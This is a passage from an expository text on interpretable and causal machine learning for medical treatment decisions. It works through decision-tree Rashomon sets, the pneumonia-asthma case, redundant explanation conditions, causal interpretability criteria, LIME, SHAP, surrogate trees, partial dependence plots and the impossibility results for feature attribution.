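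Both trees in the example are correct about averages. Patients under 65 gain 27 points on average, as the age tree predicts. But this doesn't show that age determines whether the drug works, and the absence of kidney function from the tree doesn't show that it is irrelevant. The choice of tree also affects predictions for individual patients. One patient in twenty is over 65 with good kidneys, and the age tree predicts a gain of 3 points for them when the true gain is 30.

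### Reporting rules that recur

Listing the whole Rashomon set is feasible only for small trees, but refitting gives a rough picture of it. The analyst draws perhaps 100 random resamples of the patients and repeats the entire procedure on each, including any teacher model and the pruning. A report for the kidney example might contain these invented figures:

| Finding | Trees out of 100 |
|---|---|
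| The first question is about kidney function | 81 |
| The first question is about age | 17 |
| Younger patients with good kidneys gain more than older patients with poor kidneys | 99 |

The last finding is the safest to act on, although it doesn't appear in that form in either two-leaf tree. The report should also give the range of cutoffs for each question and the share of patients who get the same recommendation from, say, at least 90 of the trees. Doctors should know that the data don't settle the decision for the other patients. The effects in the reported groups then need honest estimates.

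A rule's frequency is not the probability that it is true. All the resamples come from the same records and share their confounding.

### Using the rules on new patients

A tree that is accurate for one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's. If only half of the under-65s at a second hospital have good kidneys, the drug adds 15 points for that group instead of 27. The kidney tree would still be right, because it splits on the characteristic that changes the effect.

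Cui and Yang's test depends on an assumption they call transportability, which is that people who are alike in everything that modifies the effect have the same average effect where the tree was learned and where the trial was run. The data may lack some of those characteristics, so a tree that fails against a trial from elsewhere may still be right for the population it was learned from.

The LaLonde data may contain a real case. The training programme raised earnings by \$886 in the full sample of 722 men, but by \$1,794 in the subset with 1974 earnings on record. Imbens and Xu suggest that the difference may be partly because the men in the subset had been out of work more.

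Kim and Bastani's bound averages the error over one population, so it doesn't carry over unchanged to another. If no kind of patient is more than $w$ times as common in the new population as in the original, and the true conditional effects stay the same, the mean squared effect error in the new population is at most $w$ times the old one. In the earlier blood pressure example, an error of 5 mmHg for 1% of patients added 0.25 to the mean squared error. If such patients make up 20% of the new population, they add 5, which is 20 times as much. There is no bound for kinds of patients that the first hospital never treated. Honest confidence intervals and regret bounds have the same limitation, since they also describe averages over the original population.

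A change in the treatment is harder to handle. If the second hospital gives a different dose, or its nurses supervise patients less closely, the potential outcome "with the drug" refers to something else. Reweighting the old patients can't correct for that, so the second hospital needs new evidence.

A change in who gets the drug affects a causal rule less than a forecast. Suppose the original hospital starts assigning the drug by coin toss. The forecast that 50% of treated patients recover becomes wrong, because 65% now do, but the 10-point effect within each severity group stays the same. If a hidden confounder had biased the 10-point estimate, however, that bias would change with how the drug is assigned.

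Adopting the tree is such a change. If doctors follow it strictly, everyone in one leaf gets the drug and nobody in the other does, so overlap disappears. The hospital then can't use its new records to check whether the tree is still right, unless doctors continue to assign treatment at random for some patients in each leaf.

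## What readable rules establish about the model's own behaviour

You can find out what a decision tree predicts just by reading it, but testing it against a trial requires patients. A rule can describe the model's prediction with complete accuracy and still be dangerous to follow, as happened in a well-known project on pneumonia.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned if-then rules, including the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

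The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death correctly described both the model and the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the care that kept their death rate low.

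Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients die, and asthmatics die in 5% of cases with intensive care but would die in 20% of cases at home. The records give $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$, which is 5%, but the decision whether to send an asthmatic home depends on $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, do(\text{send home}))$, which is 20%. None of the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analyse describes hospital care, so a model can't distinguish the two probabilities. Recording the care might not have helped. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, overlap fails because the records contain no asthmatics who were sent home, and a model can't learn the 20% from them.

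The intensive care explanation is itself a judgement. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the project for a scientific meeting, the doctors thought the rule was "probably" a true pattern and suggested intensive care as the reason. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Patients who arrive earlier in the illness may be at lower risk even at home, so part of the asthmatics' advantage could be real, which matters when deciding whether to admit them. Nobody can tell how large that part is by reading the rule.

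### What readability contributed

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived.) The team still decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get more intensive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

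The researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but its weights were visible, so they could change the asthma weight from negative to zero or positive.

Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 of the project's patients with a more flexible readable model, which adds up a curve for each feature and a few heat maps for pairs of features. The model again gave asthma a negative risk score. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these two patterns, which may have a similar explanation. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that the dataset had a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients and no values between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

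None of this cost any accuracy. The readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest.

This kind of checking depends on someone finding a pattern implausible. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed, and a wrong rule that agreed with their beliefs might have gone unnoticed. The corrected weight also comes from the doctors' judgement rather than from data, so it has no statistical guarantee.

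### What the rules give without further proof

Anyone with the hospital's four-leaf tree can work out what it predicts for any patient and how any change to the patient's record would alter that prediction. These conclusions about the model are exact and need no assumptions about confounding, sample size or how the doctors chose whom to treat.

A reader can also prove statements about all patients. Comparing 90% with 80% and 40% with 30% shows that the tree never predicts a lower recovery rate with the drug than without it. A tree with more leaves has more pairs to compare, but still a finite number, so a computer can check them all.

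Some models are too large to read in full, but a reader can still work out exactly how they produce an individual prediction. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, but it computes each patient's risk from a sum of those terms, so a doctor can sort them by how much they add. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading such terms as causes. A high dose of a drug may raise the predicted risk because it marks a serious illness, and the curves the model learns for its terms can change if someone adds or removes other features and retrains it.

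### Conditions that don't affect the answer

A path through a tree is always enough to guarantee its prediction, but it may list conditions that make no difference. Suppose a clinic uses this tree:

```
Fever?
  yes -> admit
  no  -> Low oxygen?   yes: admit    no: send home
```

The tree admits everyone with low oxygen, whether or not they have a fever. But for a patient with low oxygen and no fever, the path is "no fever AND low oxygen, therefore admit", so a reader might wrongly conclude that the absence of fever counted in favour of admission.

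Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, make this precise. Let $f$ be the model and $v$ the patient's record. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the prediction if

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; f(x) = f(v).$$

An explanation is irreducible if it is sufficient and stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. For the patient above, {low oxygen} is irreducible and {fever, low oxygen} is not.

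Even the smallest possible tree can have this problem. Suppose a clinic wants to admit anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" leads to admission and a "no" leaves the same decision with nine signs. The longest path to admission therefore has nine "no" answers followed by a "yes", although the "yes" alone is enough. Izza and colleagues prove that every correct tree for such a rule has a path like this. A rule set avoids the problem because each sign can have its own rule, such as "IF low oxygen THEN admit".

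Redundant conditions are common. Izza and colleagues used two programs to train decision trees on 67 public datasets. On average, 32% of paths had at least one redundant feature with one program, and 47% with the other. In four published trees from algorithms designed to find small, accurate trees, the share was between 55% and 75%. One of these trees, which classifies finished games of noughts and crosses, has a path with five conditions when two would be enough. Another published tree, for predicting reoffending, includes the condition "no juvenile crimes" on a path whose answer would be the same with juvenile crimes. In a deep tree for thyroid data, one path has 40 tests, but five or six features are enough to guarantee its answer.

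A simple algorithm removes the redundant conditions. It drops one condition from the path and checks whether the patient could now reach a leaf with a different answer. If so, it puts the condition back. It then does the same for the next condition. In the clinic's tree, dropping "no fever" doesn't make "send home" reachable, but dropping "low oxygen" does, so the algorithm leaves out "no fever" and keeps "low oxygen". For trees from the first program, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, while training took 70 seconds.

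Siala and colleagues found even more redundancy in trees from scikit-learn, a popular Python library. Their analysis finished within an hour for 175 classification trees, and all of them contained conditions that could be deleted without changing any prediction. Deleting such a condition makes a path cover more cases, but other paths already gave those cases the same answer. On average, about a third of the conditions were redundant. This is probably because the algorithm often splits a group into two leaves that predict the same class with different degrees of confidence.

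Trees that predict treatment effects mostly avoid this redundancy, since two leaves rarely contain exactly the same number. Siala and colleagues tested trees that predict numbers and found it in none of the 20 from scikit-learn and in only 2 of 28 from another program. The problem returns when doctors turn the numbers into decisions. If they treat everyone with a predicted gain above 5 points, a condition that only separates a leaf with a gain of 12 from one with a gain of 9 affects the estimate but not the decision.

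### Rules that contradict each other

Rules in a set can conflict, so a single rule may not guarantee the prediction. Siala and colleagues prove that a rule's conditions are sufficient if no conflicting rule can apply at the same time. If the set also has no redundant conditions, each rule is an irreducible explanation that a person can read off without any calculation.

Researchers looked for conflicts by using a logic solver to check, for every pair of rules with different conclusions, whether some possible input satisfies both. In rule sets from Orange, a widely used data-mining toolkit, about half of these pairs conflicted on average. In sets from Boomer, a library that adds up the votes of many rules, 99% did. Boomer's figure is high because the library is designed to get its accuracy by combining overlapping rules, but this means that a person who reads one rule learns little about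 what the whole set will predict.

These percentages may overstate how often conflicting rules apply to real patients. The solver ruled out patients who were both over 60 and under 40, but in these tests it had no information about how different features are related. It would count a conflict between a rule for men and a rule for pregnant patients. A hospital can add these relationships to the check, and can also count how many of its own patients trigger conflicting rules.

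### Editing a record and changing a person

Suppose a tree predicts the risk of a stroke from smoking and blood pressure:

```
Smoker?
  yes -> High blood pressure?   yes: 30%    no: 20%
  no  -> High blood pressure?   yes: 20%    no: 10%
```

Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the record of a smoker with high blood pressure lowers the tree's prediction from 30% to 20%. But if this person actually stops smoking, their blood pressure may fall too. If it returns to normal in half of such people, the tree will then predict 10% for them and 20% for the rest, an average of 15%.

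The tree contains no information about how smoking affects blood pressure, so a reader can't work out the 15% from the tree alone. The 15% is also only what the tree would predict for people who stopped smoking. Their true risk could differ, for example if smokers also drink more and the records don't include alcohol.

### When data determine the answer to a what-if question

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, study when someone can work out what a model would predict for a changed person. Their main example is a model that rates whether the person in a photograph is attractive. They ask what it would have predicted if the person had not smiled. In symbols, the question is

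$$Q(W) = P(\hat Y_{W=w'} \mid X = x),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $W$ is the feature to change and $w'$ is its new value. The photograph may change in other ways as a result, since a smile also lifts the cheekbones.

They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if the observed data leave only one possible answer. Let $V$ be the recorded features of the people, such as smile, gender and cheekbones. For any two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ in the class,

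$$P_{M_1}(V, X, \hat Y) = P_{M_2}(V, X, \hat Y) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; Q_{M_1} = Q_{M_2}.$$

A "model" here includes both the predictor and the process that generates the people and their photographs. Two models can therefore give different results because their predictors differ or because smiling has different effects.

Hwang and colleagues prove that models predicting directly from the photograph are never causally interpretable in this sense, whatever feature the question is about. They illustrate this with a photograph of a smiling man and two predictors of attractiveness. One responds to the smile and the other to whatever caused it, such as a good mood that also shows in the eyes. In the data, people smile exactly when they are in this mood, so the two predictors agree on every photograph. If the man had kept a straight face in the same mood, only the second would still have rated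 him attractive.

The problem can remain even when the model uses named features instead of pixels. In the next example, the model predicts "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. The man has both. If he had not smiled, the prediction would have depended on whether his cheekbones would still have looked high.

Two accounts of smiling fit the same data, in which 60% of smiling people and 30% of unsmiling people have high cheekbones. In the first, how a person's cheekbones look without a smile is unrelated to how they look with one, so the chance that the man's would still look high without his smile is 30%. In the second, only 60% of people can ever have high cheekbones, and half of these have them even without smiling. The man is one of the 60%, so his chance is 50%. The paper also gives 50% for the second account, but it gives 20% for the first, where its own probabilities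 lead to 30%. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because no amount of data of this kind could show which account is right.

### The graphical criterion

The difficulty in the second example comes from the cheekbones, which smiling affects. Hwang and colleagues prove that a model that predicts from a set of recorded features $T$ is causally interpretable for questions about changing $W$ if and only if

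$$T \subseteq W \cup \text{ND}(W),$$

where $\text{ND}(W)$ is the set of features that $W$ doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. The model may use the changed feature itself and anything that isn't downstream of it. A model that uses smile and gender satisfies the criterion for questions about smiling, but one that also uses cheekbones doesn't.

When the criterion holds, changing the person alters none of the model's other inputs, so editing the record gives the right answer. The general formula is

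$$P(\hat Y_{w'} \mid x) = \sum_t P(\hat Y \mid w',\, t_{-W})\; P(t \mid x).$$

The analyst extracts the features $t$ from the photograph, replaces the changed feature with $w'$, keeps the remaining features $t_{-W}$, and runs the predictor. The analyst needs to know only what the changed feature affects, not the whole causal graph. But if that knowledge is wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

The stroke tree fails the criterion for questions about smoking, because smoking affects blood pressure. The hospital's tree satisfies it for questions about the drug, because the drug doesn't affect how severe the illness was beforehand. The same tree fails it for questions about severity, because severity affects whether the doctors give the drug. The criterion excludes the same variables as the earlier rule against controlling for effects of the action, so any effect model that uses only the treatment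 and pre-treatment characteristics satisfies it for questions about the treatment.

A model can satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about the world. The hospital's model that leaves out severity passes because it uses only the drug, but it is wrong about the drug's effect.

### The cost in accuracy

A model can be used to answer a question about smiling only if it leaves out the cheekbones, even if they improve its predictions. Hwang and colleagues prove that for any list of questions there is one largest permitted set of features, which contains every other permitted set. Adding questions to the list can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

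The theorem is about which features a model may use, not how much accuracy it loses without the others. It therefore does not establish the fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that the paper describes. If smile and gender already provide all the information about the label that the cheekbones do, the model can drop the cheekbones without losing accuracy.

Researchers tested the effect of leaving out a feature on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with added colours and bars. Whether the digit was high or low influenced whether a bar appeared, and was correlated with the colour. The model that used all three features was the most accurate, but it gave large errors when used to work out what it would have predicted for a different digit. Without the bar, the model was less accurate but gave correct results for a different digit. All the models gave correct results for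 a change of colour, because the colour didn't affect anything else. The researchers could check every result against the truth because the images were artificial.

Another experiment used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A model restricted to smile and gender consistently predicted that people would look more attractive if they smiled, while models that also used cheekbones, or cheekbones and an open mouth, often did not. The true answers are unknown, so the only support for the restricted model is that its predictions match common sense. The consistency of these predictions is also weak evidence, because the final step was a linear classifier, which raises the score of everyone who smiles if the weight on smiling is positive.

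*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reports a smaller conflict. In its experiments, models trained with a causal graph were competitive on test data and did especially well on what-if scenarios. Readable models within that causal structure were also competitive with complex black boxes. The accuracy a hospital would lose therefore depends on its data.

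### How far "never" depends on the question

The result for black boxes is about determining, from observational data alone, exactly what a model would predict if something about a person were changed. Other questions about the same black box do have answers.

Anyone with access to a network can run it on an edited photograph and see the exact output. The two predictors in the smile example differ only on photographs of people who are in a good mood but not smiling, and the data contains no such photographs. A researcher could ask some cheerful people not to smile, photograph them, and run the predictor on the photographs to find out which of the two it is. Nobody can do the same for smoking, because that would require scanning a patient as they would be now if they had never smoked.

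Asking for a range instead of an exact answer also helps. In the cheekbone example, nothing hidden affects both smiling and cheekbones, so the data limit the chance that the man would still be rated attractive to between 0% and 50%. The upper limit, 30/60, applies if everyone who has high cheekbones when unsmiling also has them when smiling. Both accounts give 30% as the share of all people the model would rate attractive if nobody smiled. They differ only for an individual whose smile and cheekbones we have already seen.

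Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, ask a weaker question about black boxes. They learn a causal graph from a model's predictions and a set of understandable features, allowing for hidden confounders. The graph can indicate which features may cause the prediction and which may be associated with it only through confounding. This is useful for an audit, but it doesn't show what the model would predict for a particular person if their features changed.

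A model can also be causally interpretable without being readable, because the criterion depends only on which inputs the model uses, not on how it computes its prediction. A two-line rule about the brightness of certain pixels would fail for the same reason as a deep network, because changing the person changes the pixels, but a neural network that used only smile and gender would pass. In the digit experiments, the models that passed used one neural network to extract the features and another to predict from them. So a hospital that wants rules its doctors can check, and wants to know what those rules would predict if a patient were different, has to meet both requirements separately.

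### What each guarantee covers

In the table, "nothing" means that the guarantee alone implies nothing, although other evidence may.

| Guarantee | About the world | About the model | About a single person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading of the rules | Nothing | Its output for every input | Their prediction, and the prediction for any edited version of their record |
| Irreducible explanation (Izza and colleagues) | Nothing | Which conditions are enough to fix an output | Which of their recorded features guarantee their prediction |
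| Certified optimal rule list | Nothing | No other list in the search scores better on the training data | Nothing |
| Causal interpretability (Hwang and colleagues) | Nothing, though it relies on knowing what the changed feature affects | The data determine what it would predict after the change | What it would predict for them if that feature changed |
| Honest confidence interval for a leaf | The average effect in that group, given a trial, or no unmeasured confounding and overlap | Nothing | Nothing beyond their group's average |
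| Bound on the mean squared effect error | The average error over the population, given no unmeasured confounding and overlap | For a distilled model, how closely it copies its teacher on average | Nothing, since a few people's errors can be large |
| Regret bound for a policy | The average outcome is close to that of the best policy of the same kind, under the stated causal assumptions | Nothing | Nothing |
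| Policy guarantee under limited hidden confounding | On average the policy does no worse than the baseline, up to sampling error | Nothing | Nothing |

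## Explaining a trained model afterwards, and what can be proved about the explanation

Suppose the hospital uses a neural network instead of a tree. The network has learned the recovery rates exactly: 90% with the drug and 80% without it for mild cases, and 40% and 30% for severe ones. Doctors can't interpret its weights, so they ask for an explanation of one prediction, the 40% for a severe patient who takes the drug. LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees explain the prediction in different ways, and this network is small enough to work out all three explanations by hand.

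### A linear fit around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's predictions near a single case. It has four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the patient by switching features off at random. Here that means withdrawing the drug, making the case mild, or both.
2. Ask the network for its prediction $f(z)$ for each copy $z$.
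3. Give each copy a weight $\pi(z)$ that falls with its distance from the original patient.
4. Choose a linear model $g$ that uses only a few features and makes the weighted error small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

For the hospital's network, the fit is "80%, plus 10 points for the drug, minus 50 points for a severe case". It matches all four predictions, so the error is zero.

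LIME's linear model fits the network less well when features interact. Suppose the network predicted 80% for mild cases with or without the drug, but still gave severe cases 40% with it and 30% without. If the four versions are equally common among the copies, and each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight, LIME calculates that the drug adds 6.7 points for the severe patient. The drug actually adds 10 points to the network's prediction. LIME's result would be 5 with equal weights and almost 10 with weights that fall very steeply. The user chooses how steeply they fall, so the result depends partly on that choice. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the linear model fits.

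A LIME explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In LIME's explanation for one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

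### Shapley values

SHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, divides up the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. For the severe patient the gap is 40% − 60% = −20 points. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the formula for the share of feature $i$ among $n$ features:

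$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

Here $v(T)$ is the average prediction when the features in $T$ keep this patient's values and the others vary. The formula gives the mean change in $v$ when a feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

With no features fixed, the average is 60%. Fixing the drug and drawing severity from all 200 patients raises it to 65%, and then fixing severity lowers it to 40%, so the drug contributes +5 points and severity −25. Fixing severity first takes the average from 60% to 35%, and then fixing the drug raises it to 40%. The contributions are the same in both orders, so they are the Shapley values.

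A doctor could easily misread the +5, since the network predicts 10 points more with the drug than without it. The Shapley value is smaller because half the patients already take the drug, so the average of 60% includes half of that difference. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so the software usually has to use a sample of them.

### A surrogate tree

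A surrogate tree describes the whole network instead of one prediction. Moraffah and colleagues name Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN as one of the first such methods. It grows a tree by expanding whichever node most improves the match with the network.

A tree fitted to real records runs short of data as it grows, because each split leaves fewer patients in each branch. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, get around this by inventing patients, since the black box can label any input:

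1. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the real patients' characteristics.
2. Start with a single leaf.
3. For a leaf such as "over 50 with high cholesterol", draw new artificial patients who satisfy those conditions, and let the black box label them.
4. Find the question that best separates the labels.
5. Split the leaf where this helps most, and repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size.

As the number of artificial patients per split grows, the tree provably converges to the one the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples. The proof assumes that the distribution of patients is continuous and bounded and that no two questions tie for best. It doesn't establish how closely even that ideal tree matches the black box.

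In tests on further datasets and models, the extracted trees always matched the black box better than ordinary trees did, though often only slightly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the extracted tree scored 0.957 and the ordinary tree 0.945 for a forest that classified breast tumours. For a forest trained on prostate cancer data, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818. With 20,000 artificial patients per split, two trees extracted from the same diabetes model had the same question at only 67% of their nodes on average, though the figure for an older method was just 25%.

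### What fidelity measures

None of the three methods uses the patients' recorded outcomes, except through the network.

| Method | What it is fitted to | How to check its fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions for altered copies of one patient | Weighted error on such copies |
| SHAP | Average predictions with some features fixed | The shares always add up to the gap, so the sum proves nothing; compare them with what happens when an input changes |
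| Surrogate tree | Predictions for many real or artificial patients | Agreement with the black box on held-out patients |

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still omit the part of the model that matters. A surrogate that uses only severity would predict 82% recovery for mild cases and 38% for severe ones. It contains no information about the drug, yet it accounts for 97% of the variation in the network's predictions across the hospital's 200 patients. If the hospital only checks whether the predicted chance of recovery is above 50%, the surrogate gives the same answer as the network every time.

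Fidelity also doesn't depend on how well the black box predicts. The main random forest in Bastani and colleagues' study had an $F_1$ score of only 0.24 for predicting diabetes (the score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). A perfect copy of that forest would have perfect fidelity and the same low score.

### Faithful explanations of a confounded model

The network trained without the severity column predicts 50% recovery with the drug and 70% without it. A surrogate tree faithfully reproduces this mistake, and so do LIME and SHAP. LIME shows the drug subtracting 20 points, and SHAP assigns the drug −10 points for a treated patient, the whole difference between the 50% prediction and the average of 60%.

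Bastani and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Their tree predicted a low risk of diabetes for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection. The forest and the records showed the same pattern. A physician said these diagnoses have no known link with diabetes, but that patients who have them have probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have recommended ways to lower their risk. In the same subgroup, patients with no earlier visits did have a higher rate of diabetes than patients with one. A clinic that used the forest's predictions to decide who needs preventive care would withdraw that care from the people it was helping.

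The tree revealed this pattern, which a single importance score for each feature would have missed. Abdominal pain had a correlation of about +0.01 with high risk across all patients, but −0.10 in this subgroup. None of the diagnoses in this part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important features. However, it took a physician to recognise that the pattern was not causal.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether 46 graduate students could read the tree. On a question about which conditions matter for patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with a rule list. Another question asked which smokers a quit-smoking programme should target. The researchers checked the tree's answers to such questions by changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the forest's inputs, and the answers matched. This confirms what the forest would predict for an edited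 record, but not what would happen if someone stopped smoking.

### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

A partial dependence plot gives every patient the same value of one feature, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. If $x_S$ is the chosen value, $x_{iC}$ the other characteristics of patient $i$ and $g$ the model, the plot shows

$$\bar g(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_S,\, x_{iC}).$$

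For the network that knows severity, this gives 65% with the drug and 55% without it, which is the drug's true effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain why: the formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, with every other feature as a control. They list three requirements for a causal reading:

- The model predicts well enough to be close to the true relationship.
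- The other features satisfy the back-door criterion, which rules out any that the plotted feature affects.
- The analyst has a suitable plot.

Judging whether the second requirement is met takes knowledge of how the data arose. The network without severity fails it, and its plot shows 50% and 70%. Overlap also matters, because the plot averages predictions for combinations of inputs that may be rare in the training data.

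Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They judge that air pollution doesn't affect the other recorded features, such as crime and the number of rooms. Plots from models built with three algorithms suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until it passes a high threshold, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding. In data on 398 car models, the same three algorithms gave conflicting results on whether acceleration raises or lowers fuel economy, so the first requirement can be hard to meet even with standard tools.

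When the feature does affect the others, the plot leaves out the part of its effect that passes through them. In the Boston data, houses further from the main employment centres are more expensive. But when Zhao and Hastie held an area's other features fixed, houses very close to the centres were worth more. Distance may raise prices through lower crime, for example, and holding crime fixed removes that part of the effect.

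*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show "natural direct effects" on the model's output, which are the effects of changing one feature while the others keep their existing values. It also defines a plot of the total effect, which lets the other features respond to the change and so needs a causal model of them. In the earlier stroke example, a partial dependence plot would show smoking adding 10 points to the predicted risk, whereas the total effect for smokers with high blood pressure was 15 points.

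### The dispute over Shapley values

The 65% in the Shapley calculation is also a partial dependence value, since it combines this patient's drug with every patient's severity. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead averages only over patients who took that drug, most of whom were severe cases, which gives 50%. This conditional version is hard to compute, so they approximated it with the simpler average over all patients, known as the marginal or interventional version.

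Janzing and colleagues argue that Shapley values should be defined using marginal expectations, which had been treated as an approximation, instead of conditional ones. In their example, a model uses only the first of two yes/no features that always agree. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each record whether a patient has a fever, they never disagree, and the model outputs 1 if the nurse's box is ticked and 0 otherwise. For a patient with a fever, the prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 1/2. Conditional Shapley values give each box 1/4, so half the credit goes to the doctor's box, which the model doesn't use. Marginal Shapley values give the nurse's box 1/2 and the doctor's box 0.

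They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the patients. An analyst can set one input and leave the others unchanged, so averaging over all patients is the correct way to calculate the effect of that intervention.

The case against marginal values is that they can depend on predictions for unrealistic patients, such as one with only one of the two boxes ticked. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) recounts the argument that marginal values can mislead when features are highly correlated. It proposes a third version, which lets the other features respond as they would in reality if someone changed the fixed ones. This requires causal knowledge about the features. The hospital's severe, treated patient gets different shares under each version:

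| Version | Drug | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +5 | −25 |
| Conditional | −4 | −16 |
| Causal | +3.5 | −23.5 |

Each row adds up to −20. The conditional version makes the drug look harmful because taking it is a sign of severe illness, even though the network predicts more recoveries with the drug in both groups. This in effect brings back the confounding that the network had avoided. The causal version makes severity look slightly less harmful than the marginal version does, because severe illness also leads doctors to give the drug.

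The marginal version is the best choice for a doctor asking what the network responds to. The conditional version shows what each fact reveals.

Features that nearly duplicate each other cause another problem when the hospital retrains its model. One trained model may rely mostly on the nurse's box and an equally good one on the doctor's. A ranking that is faithful to both models must change between them, so it can't be stable unless it leaves the two boxes unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

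### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one cannot safely infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the prediction, or from a zero attribution that changing the feature would do nothing. People often make both inferences.

Suppose a network predicts the chance of recovery from the dose alone. It predicts 60% for a patient on a dose of 5, and its average prediction over all patients is also 60%, so the dose gets an attribution of zero. At a dose of 6, the network could predict either 70% or 50%, as long as its predictions at other doses keep the average at 60%. We can't use the attribution to tell which it predicts, because the attribution depends on predictions for patients far from this one.

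The theorem makes two assumptions about the attribution method:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function.

SHAP satisfies both, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the data used for the average include values outside the range of changes in question. Finally, it assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to include models that behave in any specified way near the patient and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are usually flexible enough.

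Now take any two ways the model might behave near the patient, such as rising with the dose and falling with it. Someone sees only the attribution and has to say which is true. Let the specificity be the lowest chance of a correct answer over all the rising models, and the sensitivity the lowest chance over all the falling ones. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than that. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that, for any behaviour near the patient and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. A model that rises near the patient can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there.

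Ordinary training may not produce the awkward models behind this worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. They prove that for a simple family of one-feature curves with random coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction to move a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

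The theorem does not cover some questions. If the model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. The hospital's network is linear in its two yes/no features, so dividing the drug's attribution of +5 by 0.5, the difference between this patient's value of 1 and the average of 0.5, gives the right answer, 10 points. For very small changes, the gradient works because it measures the slope at the patient's own values.

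For anything else, the doctor can run the network on an edited record. Without the drug, it gives the severe patient a 30% chance.

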